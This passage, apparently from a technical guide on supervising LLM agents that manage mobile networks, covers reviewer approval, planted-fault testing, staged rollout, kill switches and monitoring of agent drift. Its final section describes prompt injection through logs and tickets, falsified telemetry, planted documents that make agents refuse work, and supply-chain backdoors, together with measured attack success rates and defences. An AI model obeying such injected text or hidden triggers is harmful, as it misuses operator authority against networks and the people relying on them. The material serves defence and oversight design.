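If the ranking captures less than two-thirds of the faults, the operator would do better to review every proposal quickly. But the operator would be slow to notice a bad ranking, because nobody reviews the proposals where the missed faults are. Suppose the reviewers also check 21 of the other 270 proposals each day, chosen at random, and catch every fault in them. They would find a fault about once in 21 days with a good ranking and about once in nine days with one that captures only half the faults. Telling a good ranking from a bad one takes months, unless the operator also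 learns of faults from incidents.

The Optus firewall shows how a ranking can fail. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025) notes that, besides the "no impact" rating, the inventory listed the equipment as low risk. An agent's confidence can distort a ranking in the same way. An agent with good traffic data for the hospital's cell might be highly confident in switching off its carrier. If the operator uses confidence in the ranking, as Cui and colleagues suggest, low confidence should move a proposal up, but high confidence should never move it down. The hospital then stays near the top because it is on the list of critical sites, whatever the agent's confidence.

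The ranking should reflect possible harm as well as the chance of error, because counting faults gives a minor fault the same weight as a serious one.

The operator would need 20 reviewers to give each of the 300 proposals 32 minutes. It can reduce the number of decisions instead. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems in which users approve a whole plan rather than each step. Where proposals can't be combined, the operator can limit the agents to the number its reviewers can examine properly, 30 a day in this example, and leave the rest of the network as it is.

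### Helping reviewers catch errors

Planting errors in proposals is the only direct way to find out whether reviewers catch them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends giving reviewers harmless proposals that contain material errors, and blocking these proposals before they can take effect. It also recommends tracking how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject proposals. These figures are easy to collect but ambiguous, since a fast approval may come from an expert or from someone who did not read the proposal.

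To estimate a detection rate of about 60% to within ten percentage points, the operator needs about 92 planted faults, which would take reviewers about 49 hours at 32 minutes each. The system that applies changes must recognise the planted proposals and refuse them even after approval, but they must look the same to the reviewer as any other proposal. The faults must also resemble real ones. Finding a missing backup site tests the reviewer's knowledge, whereas a carrier switched off at the wrong hour mostly tests whether they notice a visible error. If managers use the results to punish individuals, reviewers will probably protect themselves by rejecting good plans.

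*Trusting the Tool* reports from earlier research that reviewers also rely less on a system if they commit to a judgement before seeing its recommendation. For the carrier plan, the engineer could mark the cells that should keep both carriers before the screen shows the agent's choice. Someone who knows the hospital would probably mark the cell that serves it. This takes several minutes, so it suits only high-risk plans. It is also not sufficient, because in the drone experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, people who had first judged an alert correctly often changed their minds when the system disagreed. The software should therefore save the first judgement and send the plan to a second person if the reviewer abandons an objection without new evidence.

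Having to write a reason makes a reviewer think about something specific if the question is specific. "Which site takes over if the hospital's cell fails, and is it working tonight?" is harder to answer carelessly than "Reason for approval". The operator should require reasons for approvals as well as rejections, because requiring them only for rejections would make approval less work and push reviewers towards it. After a few weeks, people will paste in old answers, so someone has to read a sample of the answers and change the questions.

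The decline in the Anthropic test supports rotating reviewers. At 3.2 minutes per proposal, a reviewer reaches the fiftieth proposal after two hours and 40 minutes. The testers' requests were much shorter, so the same threshold may not apply, but an operator can plot its own detection rate against time on shift. However, each handover takes time, and a newcomer knows less about local exceptions.

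Reviewers who always start from the agent's plan may lose the skill to judge it. Sánchez cites a study in which doctors' unaided detection rate for adenomas, growths that can become bowel cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using AI routinely. A single before-and-after comparison can't exclude other causes. Still, an operator could have engineers write the plan without the agent one night a month. This would take a few hours of work and perhaps use some extra energy, but it would keep staff able to run the network if the agent fails.

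None of these measures will help if reviewers lack the information they need. The Optus review blamed carelessness and poor discipline. Surfing Complexity objects that the engineer who did the upgrade correctly followed a procedure that colleagues had selected and reviewed. It adds that the review did not examine why those colleagues had found the procedure reasonable. The objection is slightly overstated, since some engineers had also skipped planning meetings. But an operator whose reviewers miss a planted fault should first ask what information the reviewers could see and how much time they had.

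### The dispute over human approval

Cui and colleagues argue that human approval must remain the final authority for high-impact changes, because the people who run a network know things that no database contains. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly describes human oversight as the safeguard that every legal regime relies on.

The opposing view is that approval delays changes and adds little safety. The Anthropic test supports this view more strongly than the headline figures suggest. Testers refused only six dangerous commands that the classifier had allowed. Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 of 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. On this view, people should set the goals and review overall results, and let programs check individual actions.

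Defenders of approval can answer that the test left out the cases that need human reviewers. The planted commands were recognisably dangerous from their text alone, so a program could catch them too. But a classifier that reads only the carrier plan cannot know about the crew at the backup site. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that people who review only overall performance notice harm to individuals late, and at a hospital that is too late. Anthropic itself still advises human review of high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, which includes mobile networks.

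Sceptics reply that whenever an engineer catches such a fault, the operator can connect the missing source or write a rule, so people gradually have less to catch. An approval that nobody takes seriously is worse than none, because others rely on it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* points out that if approvals are a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than the policy states. An operator may then report Level 3 while running at Level 4 without the safeguards that Level 4 needs.

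Both sides are partly right, and an operator can test which is right about a given kind of change. It should count the faults that reviewers catch after every automated check has passed, and plant some faults that depend on facts outside the agent's data. If reviewers of small, reversible changes find almost nothing in several hundred plans and also miss the planted faults, their approval mostly adds delay. The operator should then tighten the automated limits and move the reviewers to riskier work. This count, like the cost calculation for reviews, can't justify dropping approval for changes that could cut off emergency calls.

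## Applying the change, watching it and undoing it

An approved plan still rests on forecasts that have not been tested on the live network. Suppose the agent has replaced the hospital's cell and the railway cells on its list with ordinary ones, and an engineer has approved the new list of 12. The operator now has to apply the plan so that any remaining mistake harms few customers and engineers can find and undo it quickly.

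### A few cells first

In a staged rollout, the operator applies a change to a small part of the network, waits, checks the results and only then extends the change. Engineers call this first part a canary. NGMN suggests a canary mode as one way to introduce highly autonomous systems. Hossain and Aljoby list staged activation among the controls that LLM-written configurations need beyond schema checks. Neither source gives figures for how many faults staged rollouts catch.

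The energy plan could start with two cells for three nights, go to six cells for a week and then cover all 12. At each stage, the operator compares the changed cells with similar cells that keep both carriers, because a storm can raise the dropped-call rate everywhere. The estimated effect is

(changed cells after − before) − (untouched cells after − before).

If the rate rises from 0.50% to 0.62% in the changed cells and from 0.50% to 0.58% in the unchanged ones, the plan accounts for 0.04 of the 0.12 percentage point rise in the changed cells. The comparison cells should have similar traffic and terrain but should not border the changed cells, because phones that lose a capacity carrier may connect to neighbouring cells instead. If service then worsens equally in both groups, the estimated effect is zero.

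The waiting period depends on the number of calls. If each cell carries 100 calls an hour, two cells carry 800 between 01:00 and 05:00. If 0.5% of calls normally drop, an average of four drop each night, and anything from one to eight is normal. Even if the operator knows the normal rate exactly, it needs about 2,000 calls, or three nights, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 1%. Having the same chance of detecting a rise to 0.6% takes about 41,000 calls, which is more than seven weeks with two cells but only nine nights with 12. The first stage therefore reveals only severe faults, such as a carrier that fails to come back on.

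A trial on two cells also can't show what happens when neighbouring cells lose their carriers at the same time, so each expansion is a new test. The operator should write down the stopping conditions before the rollout starts, before anyone has a reason to excuse a bad result.

Staging doesn't help when the change affects a system that the whole network shares. In the AT&T outage, a single new element cut off every device within three minutes. Operators have to show that a change like that works in a laboratory or on an isolated part of the network before applying it.

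### A change that reverts unless someone confirms it

Some mistakes block their own repair. If a new filter on a router cuts its link to the management system, engineers can't send the command that would remove the filter, and someone may have to drive to the site. NETCONF has an optional feature for this case, called confirmed commit. Enns (2011), in *NETCONF Protocol*, the standard itself, sets out how to use it safely:

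1. Lock the configuration so that nobody else can change it.
2. Save a copy of the running configuration.
3. Load the new configuration into a separate workspace on the device and validate it there.
4. Commit it with the "confirmed" option, which starts a timer of 600 seconds unless the engineer sets another value.
5. Test the device in its new state.
6. Send a second commit to make the change permanent, then release the lock.

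If the second commit doesn't arrive in time, the device automatically returns to its earlier configuration. Juniper Networks' *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF* explains that this restores access to the device if the change has cut it off. The device also reverts if it reboots or if the management session that made the change ends.

An engineer can set a "persist" option so that the change survives if the session is lost. Any later session with the right token can then confirm or cancel it. A correction in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* lets a device continue such a commit after a reboot instead of reverting, so the engineer can't rely on a reboot to undo the change.

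The protection also depends on what triggers the confirmation. If the agent's script always sends the second commit, the timer helps only when the change has broken the script's connection to the device. A separate program should confirm the change, but only after that program has reached the device, placed an ordinary call and made a test call to the emergency service. Ten minutes is too short to expose faults that depend on traffic. A change that passes its tests at 01:10 may still overload a cell when a concert ends at 02:00.

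When a change covers several devices, the operator must decide whether partial success is acceptable. It is for the energy plan, because the operator loses only 2 kWh of savings if one of the 12 carriers stays on. A new private network that runs through several routers has to work on all of them or on none. For such changes, Enns recommends locking, changing and testing all the devices in parallel, and restoring all of them if any step fails. A failure while the final confirmations are going out can still leave the network partly changed. Enns considers that a complete guarantee across devices would take too many resources to be practical.

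The lock also matters when the device reverts a change, because the device restores its whole earlier configuration. Without a lock, this could erase a change that another engineer or agent made in the meantime.

### An alarm for slow deterioration

Once a change is permanent, the operator depends on KPI alarms. An alarm that goes off when the dropped-call rate passes 1% will miss a rate that settles at 0.9%, even if the normal rate is 0.5%. The cumulative-sum test catches such a rise by adding up small excesses:

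S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − baseline − allowance).

Here x(t) is the latest reading and S(t) is the running total, which starts at zero. The allowance keeps small excesses from accumulating, and the maximum keeps the total from falling below zero, so that good hours don't hide later bad ones. With a baseline of 0.5%, an allowance of 0.1 and an alarm above 0.5, the calculation runs as follows.

| Reading | Dropped-call rate | Calculation | Total |
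|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 0 + 0.6 − 0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8% | 0 + 0.8 − 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.2 + 0.9 − 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.9% | 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.6 | 0.8, alarm |

The third total equals the alarm level but does not exceed it, so the alarm comes at the fourth reading.

A lower alarm level gives earlier warnings but more false ones. With 12 cells and 1,200 calls an hour, chance alone moves the hourly rate by about 0.2 percentage points. By a standard approximation, an alarm level of 0.5 then produces a false alarm about every 70 readings, or every 17 nights at four readings a night. It detects a lasting rise to 0.8% after about three readings. An alarm level of 1.0 produces a false alarm only about every eight months, but it takes nearly six readings to detect the same rise, so the warning comes on the second night.

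The right alarm level depends on how much harm a false alarm would do. If the alarm switches the energy plan's carriers back on, a false one wastes at most 24 kWh, so the operator can set the level low and let software react on its own. If the change repaired a fault, undoing it would bring the fault back, so an engineer should decide whether to undo it.

With hourly readings, the fourth one arrives at 05:00, when the carriers come back on anyway. The cumulative sum is therefore useful for finding slow deterioration over several nights. For sudden faults, the operator needs immediate triggers, such as ten minutes without a successful call in a normally busy cell.

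Operators can only set alarms on quantities they measure. iTnews' *Optus firewall upgrade behind 13-hour Triple Zero outage* reports that national call volumes looked normal after the firewall change at Optus. Stephen Rue, the chief executive, said that the company did not specifically monitor whether its network was carrying emergency calls. Customers attempted an emergency call about every 80 seconds on average, so an alarm on failed emergency calls would probably have gone off within the first hour. But someone also has to act on an alarm, and Newell's *Optus triple-0 failure* reports that the independent review found a workplace culture that slowed crisis response.

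### Predicting failures before they happen

Researchers have tried to give engineers more warning of failures by training models to recognise the signs that precede them. They use the term "intent drift" for a network's gradual departure from its stated goal.

In *LEAD-Drift*, Hossain and Aljoby (2026) trained a small neural network to predict from measurements such as processor load and response time whether a service that collects telemetry would fail within a set period. On synthetic data, the network detected every failure, gave an average of 54 minutes' warning and raised 0.81 false alarms a day. It gave 3.4 minutes less warning than a simpler weighted score of the same measurements, but raised 80% fewer false alarms.

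The simulated service failed about once a day, so more than half of the alarms were real. If a service failed only once a month with the same false-alarm rate, engineers would see about 24 false alarms for every real one, and many would stop checking the alarms.

In *Untangling Co-Drift*, Hossain and Aljoby (2026) extended the approach to three connected services, which collect telemetry, analyse it and deliver commands. A fault in one soon shows up in the others. For example, when the analysis service runs short of processing power, telemetry queues up and commands slow down. Their system, MILD, predicts failures and identifies the service where the trouble began. They tuned its alarms on separate data to keep false alarms within a daily limit.

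| Test of MILD | Failures detected | Average warning | False alarms a day: limit | False alarms a day: measured | Correct cause named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | 98.9% | 100 min | 1 | 5.0 | 89.7% |
| Services running on a test computer | 91.3% | 32 min | 3 | 8.2 | 66.8% |
| Emulated wide-area network | 92.1% | 8.6 min | 3 | 8.3 | 89.0% |

The false-alarm rate was almost three to five times the limit in all three tests, so an operator can't assume that a limit it sets during tuning will hold on new data. Some warnings were shorter partly because the researchers trained the three versions to look 120, 50 and 15 minutes ahead. But an average of 8.6 minutes barely gives an engineer time to read the alarm and choose a response, so a network where faults spread that fast needs responses that people approved in advance.

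In the second test, MILD named the wrong cause, or none, for a third of the failures. If software automatically undid the latest change to the service MILD named, it would often undo a harmless one. The warning could still be a good reason to pause every rollout in progress while an engineer investigates.

Neither study used a live network or monitored a language model. But the slow commands in the MILD example matter for rollback, because the fault that makes a rollback necessary may also delay the command to carry it out. A timer on the device itself, as in a confirmed commit, does not depend on that command.

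### Watching the model as well as the network

A model's proposals can get worse while the network still looks healthy, because the checks and the reviewers catch the bad ones. The operator should track the agent's output separately from the network's health. Each of the signals below can also rise for harmless reasons, so a rise is a reason to investigate but does not by itself show that the model is at fault.

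| Signal | What to count | A harmless cause of a rise |
|---|---|---|
| Schema failures | Drafts that fail the YANG check at the first attempt | An equipment update has changed the YANG model. |
| Rejections | Plans that engineers refuse | A stricter reviewer has joined the team. |
| Overrides | Plans that engineers edit and live actions that they countermand | A festival season has brought many local exceptions. |
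| Rollbacks | Applied changes that a person or an alarm reverses | Someone has set an alarm level too low. |
| Unusual tool use | Calls to tools the agent rarely needs, or far more calls than usual | Engineers have begun to make a new kind of request. |
| Disagreement on test cases | Saved requests that now produce a different answer | Answers vary at random between runs. |

A fall in rejections can also be a warning, since it may mean either that the plans are better or that reviewers are tired. Planting errors in some plans can show whether reviewers still catch them. Unusual tool use deserves the quickest response. For example, an agent that manages energy use has no reason to query subscriber records, so if it does, it may be stuck in a loop or someone may have manipulated it.

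These rates are useful only when there are enough proposals. Suppose an operator's agents make 300 proposals a day and first-attempt schema failures rise from 2% to 5%. Daily failures then rise from 6 to 15, which engineers can see within a day or two. But an agent that makes one plan a night would take 20 nights on average to produce its first failure, even at the higher rate.

The operator can fill this gap by rerunning saved test cases. It saves perhaps 50 past requests with the tool results the agent received at the time, so that any difference in the answers comes from the agent. The set should include difficult cases, such as the hospital with its backup site under maintenance. Running each case several times separates a real change from random variation.

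The operator should run the test set every week and before any change to the model, prompt, tools or document collection. One new failure on a critical case should stop the update, even if the total score improves. For example, a new model may pass 48 cases where the old one passed 47, yet fail the hospital case that the old one got right. If the vendor hosts the model and can change it without notice, the operator should run a shorter set every day.

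Passing all fifty cases does not prove that an update is safe, because by the rule of three it shows only that the failure rate on such cases is probably below 6%. After passing, the new version should first draft plans alongside the old one, without authority to apply them. The operator should also keep the old version available so that it can roll back the agent as well as the network.

NGMN describes a related problem, policy drift, in which an agent or the network slowly moves away from the desired state. It recommends using anomaly detection to find this drift and then correcting it. Comparing each plan only with last week's would miss slow drift, because each change looks small. The fixed test cases and the operator's written limits provide a constant reference for comparison.

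### Stopping the agent without stopping the network

NGMN requires a kill switch that engineers can activate manually and that also activates automatically when a KPI crosses a red line, an agent runs out of control or security fails. The switch must shut the system down in a controlled way rather than crash it, protecting the live network and saving all operational data, including logs. NGMN also requires fallback modes that keep the network running without the agent.

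The energy plan shows why the manner of stopping matters. If an engineer halts the agent at 02:00 and the agent was due to send the 05:00 command, 12 capacity carriers stay off into the morning rush. NGMN does not prescribe a sequence, but a reasonable one for this agent has five steps:

1. The access system withdraws the agent's right to make changes. This step must not depend on the agent's cooperation.
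2. A conventional controller takes over the agent's unfinished work and completes or reverses any change that is only partly in place.
3. The controller switches the carriers back on a few at a time, because returning everything at once can cause its own overload.
4. The system saves the logs, the agent's current plan and the state of the network.
5. It alerts the engineer on duty and lists everything the agent had changed that night.

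Afterwards, the network runs in its fallback mode. Here, either all carriers stay on or a fixed timetable replaces the agent. The fallback has to be ready beforehand, and staff have to practise it. A drill every few months would show whether the switch works and how long the handover takes. According to NGMN, existing frameworks give too little guidance on how engineers should override agents at runtime, which could lead to inconsistent safety practices.

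A kill switch can also do harm. Stopping an agent halfway through restoring service after a storm could prolong the outage, so its controller needs to be able to finish the repair. The energy agent's kill switch can have sensitive triggers, because stopping that agent uses only a little more electricity.

### What nobody can undo

Rolling back a change restores the earlier configuration but does not undo the failures that occurred before the rollback. A correction at 02:20 does not help a person whose emergency call failed at 02:10. Information about an outage can also come too late to help. Urgent Communications' *FCC report outlines cause of AT&T’s February outage, impact on FirstNet* reports that in 2024 AT&T told subscribers of FirstNet, its network for emergency services, about an outage almost an hour after restoring their service.

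Restoring the old settings does not recharge a battery. Suppose a base station draws 2 kW and has an 8 kWh backup battery, enough for four hours. An agent that runs the site on its battery when electricity is expensive might use half of that. If a storm then cuts the power, the site fails after two hours instead of four. A satellite pass cannot be repeated either. If the capacity went to the wrong region between 14:20 and 14:27, the next chance to serve the right one may come more than an hour and a half later.

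For harms like these, the operator needs limits that apply before the action, such as a minimum charge below which no agent may drain the battery. Fast rollback does not justify requiring fewer approvals for such an action.

### Conflicts between agents that obey their limits

Two agents can disrupt a network even if neither breaks a rule. Suppose a cell's coverage carrier can handle 110 Mbit/s and its capacity carrier another 190 Mbit/s. The energy agent is allowed to switch off the capacity carrier when the load falls below 30% of the total capacity, and a performance agent is allowed to switch it on when the coverage carrier's load exceeds 60%. At 75 Mbit/s, the load is 25% of the total capacity, so the energy agent switches the capacity carrier off. The coverage carrier's load then rises to 68%, and the performance agent switches the capacity carrier back on. The cycle repeats for as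 long as traffic stays at that level, and phones have to change carriers each time.

Better rules can stop this cycle. The energy agent should switch off the carrier only if the load on the coverage carrier would then stay below, say, 50%. The gap between 50% and 60% keeps small fluctuations from triggering either agent, and a minimum of an hour between switches limits the disruption if the rules still conflict. An alarm should also go off when any setting changes back and forth more than twice in a night.

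Agents can each stay within their own limits and still be dangerous together. For example, if an energy agent may switch off 12 carriers and a maintenance agent may take two sites off the air, together they could leave a district with no spare coverage. The operator therefore needs a shared limit for each district, and the software that enforces it has to count everything out of service, whichever agent or person caused it.

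The agents also need a common view of what is happening. NGMN warns that agents in different parts of the network may work against each other because they have inconsistent information, and notes that the industry has no standard way for them to share information. Kuljesh Puri of Persistent Systems, a technology supplier, also argues for shared data and coordination in *Telecom’s next AI gains will come from agents that work together*. Hossain and Aljoby still consider it an open question how to prevent instability among control loops with different goals.

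Until the industry has an answer, the simplest protection is to let only one agent at a time change each setting. While the energy agent runs its trial, the performance agent may read the settings of the trial and comparison cells but not change them. This also keeps the comparison fair, because retuning the comparison cells would distort the result.

### When the satellite is out of contact

The satellite operator can't watch the change and intervene in the same way, because in the running example contact with the ground ends at 14:08 and the satellite serves the two regions from 14:20 to 14:27. Suppose the operator has approved a shift of 8% of beam capacity instead of the 20% the agent proposed. Everything that might be needed to limit or reverse the shift must be on board before 14:08.

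An ordinary confirmed commit would fail here. If the satellite used NETCONF and the operator sent the change at 14:07, the session would end a minute later and the satellite would revert before reaching either region. With the persist option and the default timer, it would revert at 14:17, which is still too early. With the persist option and a timer of 1,200 seconds, the operator could leave the change unconfirmed, and the satellite would keep the new split until 14:27 and then return to the old one without any command from the ground. The operator would also have to find out whether the satellite continues or reverts after a reboot, since the corrected standard allows either.

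The timer limits how long a mistake lasts, but seven minutes without capacity could still harm an aircraft or a rescue team. The satellite therefore needs preloaded limits that its own software enforces. It could reject any shift of more than 10% and return the borrowed capacity at once if the quieter region falls below the guaranteed 400 Mbit/s. If it misses two scheduled contacts in a row, it could drop every setting from the agent and use a default split that engineers have tested. That default is safer than the previous configuration, which may also have come from the agent.

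Staged rollout is still possible, but it takes several passes. The operator could begin with a 2% shift on one satellite and have it store its measurements. At the next contact, engineers would compare these with measurements from earlier passes over the same regions at the same time of day before allowing a larger shift or adding a second satellite.

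## Protecting the model from manipulated inputs and tools

The checks, simulations and reviews described so far guard mainly against accidental mistakes. An attacker who can change what the agent reads can cause the same mistakes on purpose, without access to the equipment. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run networks and IT systems, calls this a confused-deputy problem, in which the attacker gets the agent to misuse authority that the attacker lacks.

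### Where false content can enter

The examples in the table are invented.

| Route | How false content gets in | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Telemetry and logs | A compromised base station reports false figures, or an outsider's text ends up in an error log. | Busy cells look empty. |
| Trouble tickets | Someone adds a false comment. | The agent treats a change as already approved. |
| Retrieved manuals | Someone edits a shared document or plants a new one. | The agent follows a harmful procedure, or refuses to work. |
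| Customer requests | A customer words a question so as to get around the rules. | The agent reveals network maps or other customers' records. |
| Tools | An attacker alters a tool or its results. | A forecast shows spare capacity that does not exist. |
| Other agents | An impostor or a compromised agent sends a message. | The energy agent relies on a false report. |
| Supply chain | Someone tampers with a model or program before delivery. | The model behaves normally until a particular input appears. |

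Logs can carry manipulated text, which is easy to overlook because the operator's own equipment writes them. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that an accurate record of a request includes whatever text the sender put in it. For example, the log of a failed login may contain the name the visitor typed. *Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN* (2026) warns that telecom agents also read text from suppliers' interfaces and from phones. If agents in the radio, transport and core networks share one protocol for tools and context, an attack that starts at the edge could spread to all three.

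Some attackers want to steal information rather than cause a bad configuration. *A Survey of Security, Privacy, and Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) lists internal configurations, network topologies and customer records among the things a hostile user might extract. Other attackers may want to disable the agent. Cui and colleagues note that a flood of requests, or a loop between agents, could exhaust the system and delay the response to an incident, and they recommend rate limits and quotas.

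### Why text can act as an instruction

A conventional controller reads a load figure from a field that can hold only a number, but a language model receives the operator's rules, the engineer's request, manuals and log entries as one sequence of text. Training makes the model likely to follow the rules and the request and to treat the rest as information, but nothing in the model enforces this distinction. A sentence in a ticket that is worded as an order can therefore change what the model does. Engineers call this prompt injection. It is indirect when the text arrives in material the model retrieves rather than in a user's message.

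False evidence can have the same effect on the model as an injected instruction. An attacker can plant a log entry that suggests a plausible but wrong cause for a fault, or falsify a load figure without adding any text.

A schema check stops neither kind of attack, because a command to switch off a capacity carrier at 01:00 passes the check whether the load figures behind it are true or false.

### Protecting data before the model reads it

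Authentication protects telemetry on its way from the equipment. Each base station signs its reports with a secret key, and the receiving software rejects any report with a wrong signature or an old sequence number. This stops outsiders from altering reports in transit, inventing them or replaying old ones. *Rogue Cell* (2025) describes earlier laboratory work in which attackers injected false KPI reports on the link between base stations and an open-RAN controller. The operator has to manage keys on every device, including old equipment that may not support them. Authentication also does not detect false figures from a base station under an attacker's control, because the station still signs them with a valid key.

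An attacker can also alter data after they arrive. *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN* (2025) considers a malicious application on the controller that can write to a database shared with other applications, and notes that such databases lack robust authentication. The agent's software should therefore verify signatures both when data arrive and when it reads them. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) suggests two further signs of tampering: a mismatch between the events sent and received, and a single source that dominates the statistics.

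Statistical detectors can catch some false figures from compromised equipment. In *KPI Poisoning*, Alimohammadi, Chatzimiltis and colleagues (2025) rate energy saving as one of the two uses where false KPIs could do the most harm, because a controller acting on them might switch off a group of cells. They emulated three base stations and 50 phones, inflated some phones' measurements by factors of 1.2 to 1.5, and trained a neural network to detect the false records. It detected between 62% and 99% of them, and did best with large distortions and long sequences of reports. A later version, described by Alimohammadi, Mayhoub and colleagues (2025) in *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework...*, detected 98–99% and wrongly flagged only 0.01–0.02% of genuine records. With 500 phones, it delayed the data by less than 80 milliseconds, which is short enough for a one-second control loop.

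If those 500 phones each report once a second, wrongly flagging even 0.01% of reports produces 180 false flags an hour. Software can discard the flagged records, but engineers could not investigate them all. The researchers also trained and tested the detectors on the same kind of distortion. All their false figures were too high, whereas someone attacking the energy plan would make the figures too low. Neither study measured how often false figures changed a controller's decision, so neither shows how much harm the detector prevents.

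To ensure that documents have a known origin, the operator can let the agent retrieve only manuals that a named owner has reviewed and signed. This keeps out documents from unknown sources, but reviews take staff time and may delay an urgent correction from a supplier. An insider or someone using a stolen account can still approve a bad document. The survey of network and IT agents also describes planted documents that make an agent refuse to work, possibly during an outage. It recommends limiting the number of refusals and keeping a backup source of documents.

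### Cleaning logs and tickets

The operator can remove outsiders' text from logs before the agent reads them. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, tested this defence on agents that diagnose faults in IT systems. Acting as attackers without inside access, they sent requests that caused errors and put text of their choice into the telemetry. The text contained a plausible but false diagnosis and a harmful remedy, such as returning to an insecure version of a program.

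The test covered three applications, two agent designs, two OpenAI models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three harmful remedies, with five runs of each combination. The paper reports that the agents chose the attackers' remedy in 90% of the 180 runs, although its count of 20 failed attacks gives 89%. Agents often added true details to the false diagnosis, such as the exact version of the web server. A human reviewer would probably find such a diagnosis more convincing, because outside attackers could not have known those details.

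To set up the defence, the operator sends a harmless marker string through every public entry point and finds the kinds of telemetry entry that contain it. A language model drafts a template for each kind, and a person should check the templates. When the agent later requests telemetry, software replaces the outsider's text with a label such as "User#12". The researchers repeated their attacks with this defence in place, and none succeeded. They also report no practical loss in the agents' ability to diagnose faults.

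This is the strongest result for cleaning text, but it depends on a thorough setup. The defence misses entry points that nobody found and entries with no regular structure, and the operator must update the templates when the software changes. It also does not check whether measurements are true.

Tickets are harder to clean because the free text is often the useful part. A separate model with no access to tools can fill in a short form with the site, the time and a symptom from a fixed list, so that the agent sees only the form. This removes most hidden instructions, but also anything the form has no field for. If a technician had mentioned the work at the hospital's backup site in a comment, the agent would not see it. The form can also contain false entries.

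### Separating evidence from authority

The next defence is to tell the model which text it may obey. The operator can add a warning to the prompt, repeat it after the untrusted text, or put markers around that text. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods with controls outside the model. Of its 130 synthetic network-operations cases, 80 contained an attack in a ticket, log, manual or chat message. Half of the attacks were obvious, and half made plausible claims, such as that a manager had already approved a change. Three small open models each chose one action per case, which gave 240 attack runs.

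| Defence | Unsafe actions, obvious attacks | Unsafe actions, plausible attacks | Useful actions, all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 97.5% | 16.7% |
| Warning in the prompt | 13.5% | 37.8% | 72.7% |
| Warning repeated after the text | 10.8% | 32.5% | 75.0% |
| Markers around the text | 8.3% | 28.3% | 77.5% |
| Second model call as judge | 5.0% | 15.0% | 84.6% |
| Ban on all configuration changes | 5.0% | 5.0% | 94.2% |
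| Check against approval records | 0% | 0% | 99.2% |

Prompt-based methods added almost no overhead and prevented most unsafe actions, but their effect depended heavily on the model. With markers around the text, Llama3.1-8B took an unsafe action in 1.3% of attacks and Qwen2.5-7B in 48.8%. An operator that replaces its model therefore can't assume that its old prompt will still protect against attacks.

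The ban on configuration changes scores well in the table, but it also blocked all 30 legitimate, approved changes. It did not stop the agent from revealing the network's topology, which accounts for the remaining 5%. The check against approval records allowed all 30 approved changes. It compares the tool, the device, the exact change and the maintenance window with the operator's change-management system, which the attacker could not alter. The researchers did not test the repeated warning, the markers or the judge on approved changes, so how much those three would interfere with legitimate work is unknown.

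The zero in the last row is largely a result of the test's design, because the gate refuses any configuration change without a matching approval and none of the attacks had one. The gate also stopped the unsafe topology requests that the ban had let through. An operator has good reason to use such a gate, but it will still let a harmful plan through if false figures persuade an engineer to approve it.

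### Restricting and verifying the tools

A typed tool accepts only named fields with limited values, for example a cell, a start time and an end time. An agent with such a tool can't install software, whereas the agents that Pasquini and colleagues attacked could run general system commands. Cui and colleagues recommend also checking what tools return. A returned field that can hold only a number can't contain a hidden instruction. However, engineers have to build a tool for each task, and the agent can't improvise when an unusual fault needs a different one. Typed tools also accept harmful values that fall within the permitted range.

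Giving an agent only the rights it needs (least privilege) limits the damage an attacker can do. An energy agent with no right to read customer records can't reveal them, however an attacker words the request. The attacker can still misuse the rights the agent has. Restricting those rights also makes more work for engineers, who must handle every task that falls outside them.

The tools may also have been altered. In the later open-RAN study, Alimohammadi and colleagues had the controller send each application a random number every five seconds. The application calculated a fingerprint from this number and the contents of its memory, and the controller compared it with one from a trusted copy. This check detected every code injection in their tests and took about 0.67 milliseconds per megabyte. It can't detect an application that was already malicious when the operator made the trusted copy.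 If a vendor hosts the model, the operator has no copy to compare. It can rerun saved test cases, but these would probably miss a hidden behaviour that needs a rare trigger.

### False load figures in the carrier plan

Suppose an attacker controls the base station at a site with three ordinary cells in a nightlife district. Between 01:00 and 05:00, the cells carry 125, 50 and 35 Mbit/s, or 210 in total, but for a week the base station reports 12, 10 and 8. The agent includes all three cells in its plan.

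Most of the defences fail here. The signature is valid, there is no text to clean, and the figures are normal for a quiet cell. The solver finds ample capacity, and the digital twin gives the same result because it uses the same figures. The agent's rationale, that traffic is low, accurately reflects its input. The engineer sees the same low figures and approves. At 01:00, the first cell has 125 Mbit/s of traffic on a coverage carrier that can handle 110 Mbit/s.

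The measurement that exposes the lie comes from the transport network. Everything the phones at the site send and receive also crosses the link to the rest of the network, and a router at the far end counts it. With Lᵢ for the reported load of cell i, h for the share of extra data that the link adds (10% here) and R for the router's figure, the two sources agree if

|R − (1 + h) × Σ Lᵢ| ≤ 0.1 × R.

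The router measures 231 Mbit/s, but the reported loads predict only 33. The gap of 198 is far above the permitted 23.

*CrossCheck* (2026) supports this approach with evidence from a large wide-area network. It compares the traffic demands given to a network controller with counters on the routers. Running beside the live controller, it caught one invalid input and raised no false alarms. In simulations, it caught up to 100% of demand errors larger than 5% and tolerated errors in up to 30% of the telemetry. Nothing suggests that the invalid input was an attack, but the comparison works the same way whether an input is wrong by accident or deliberately falsified.

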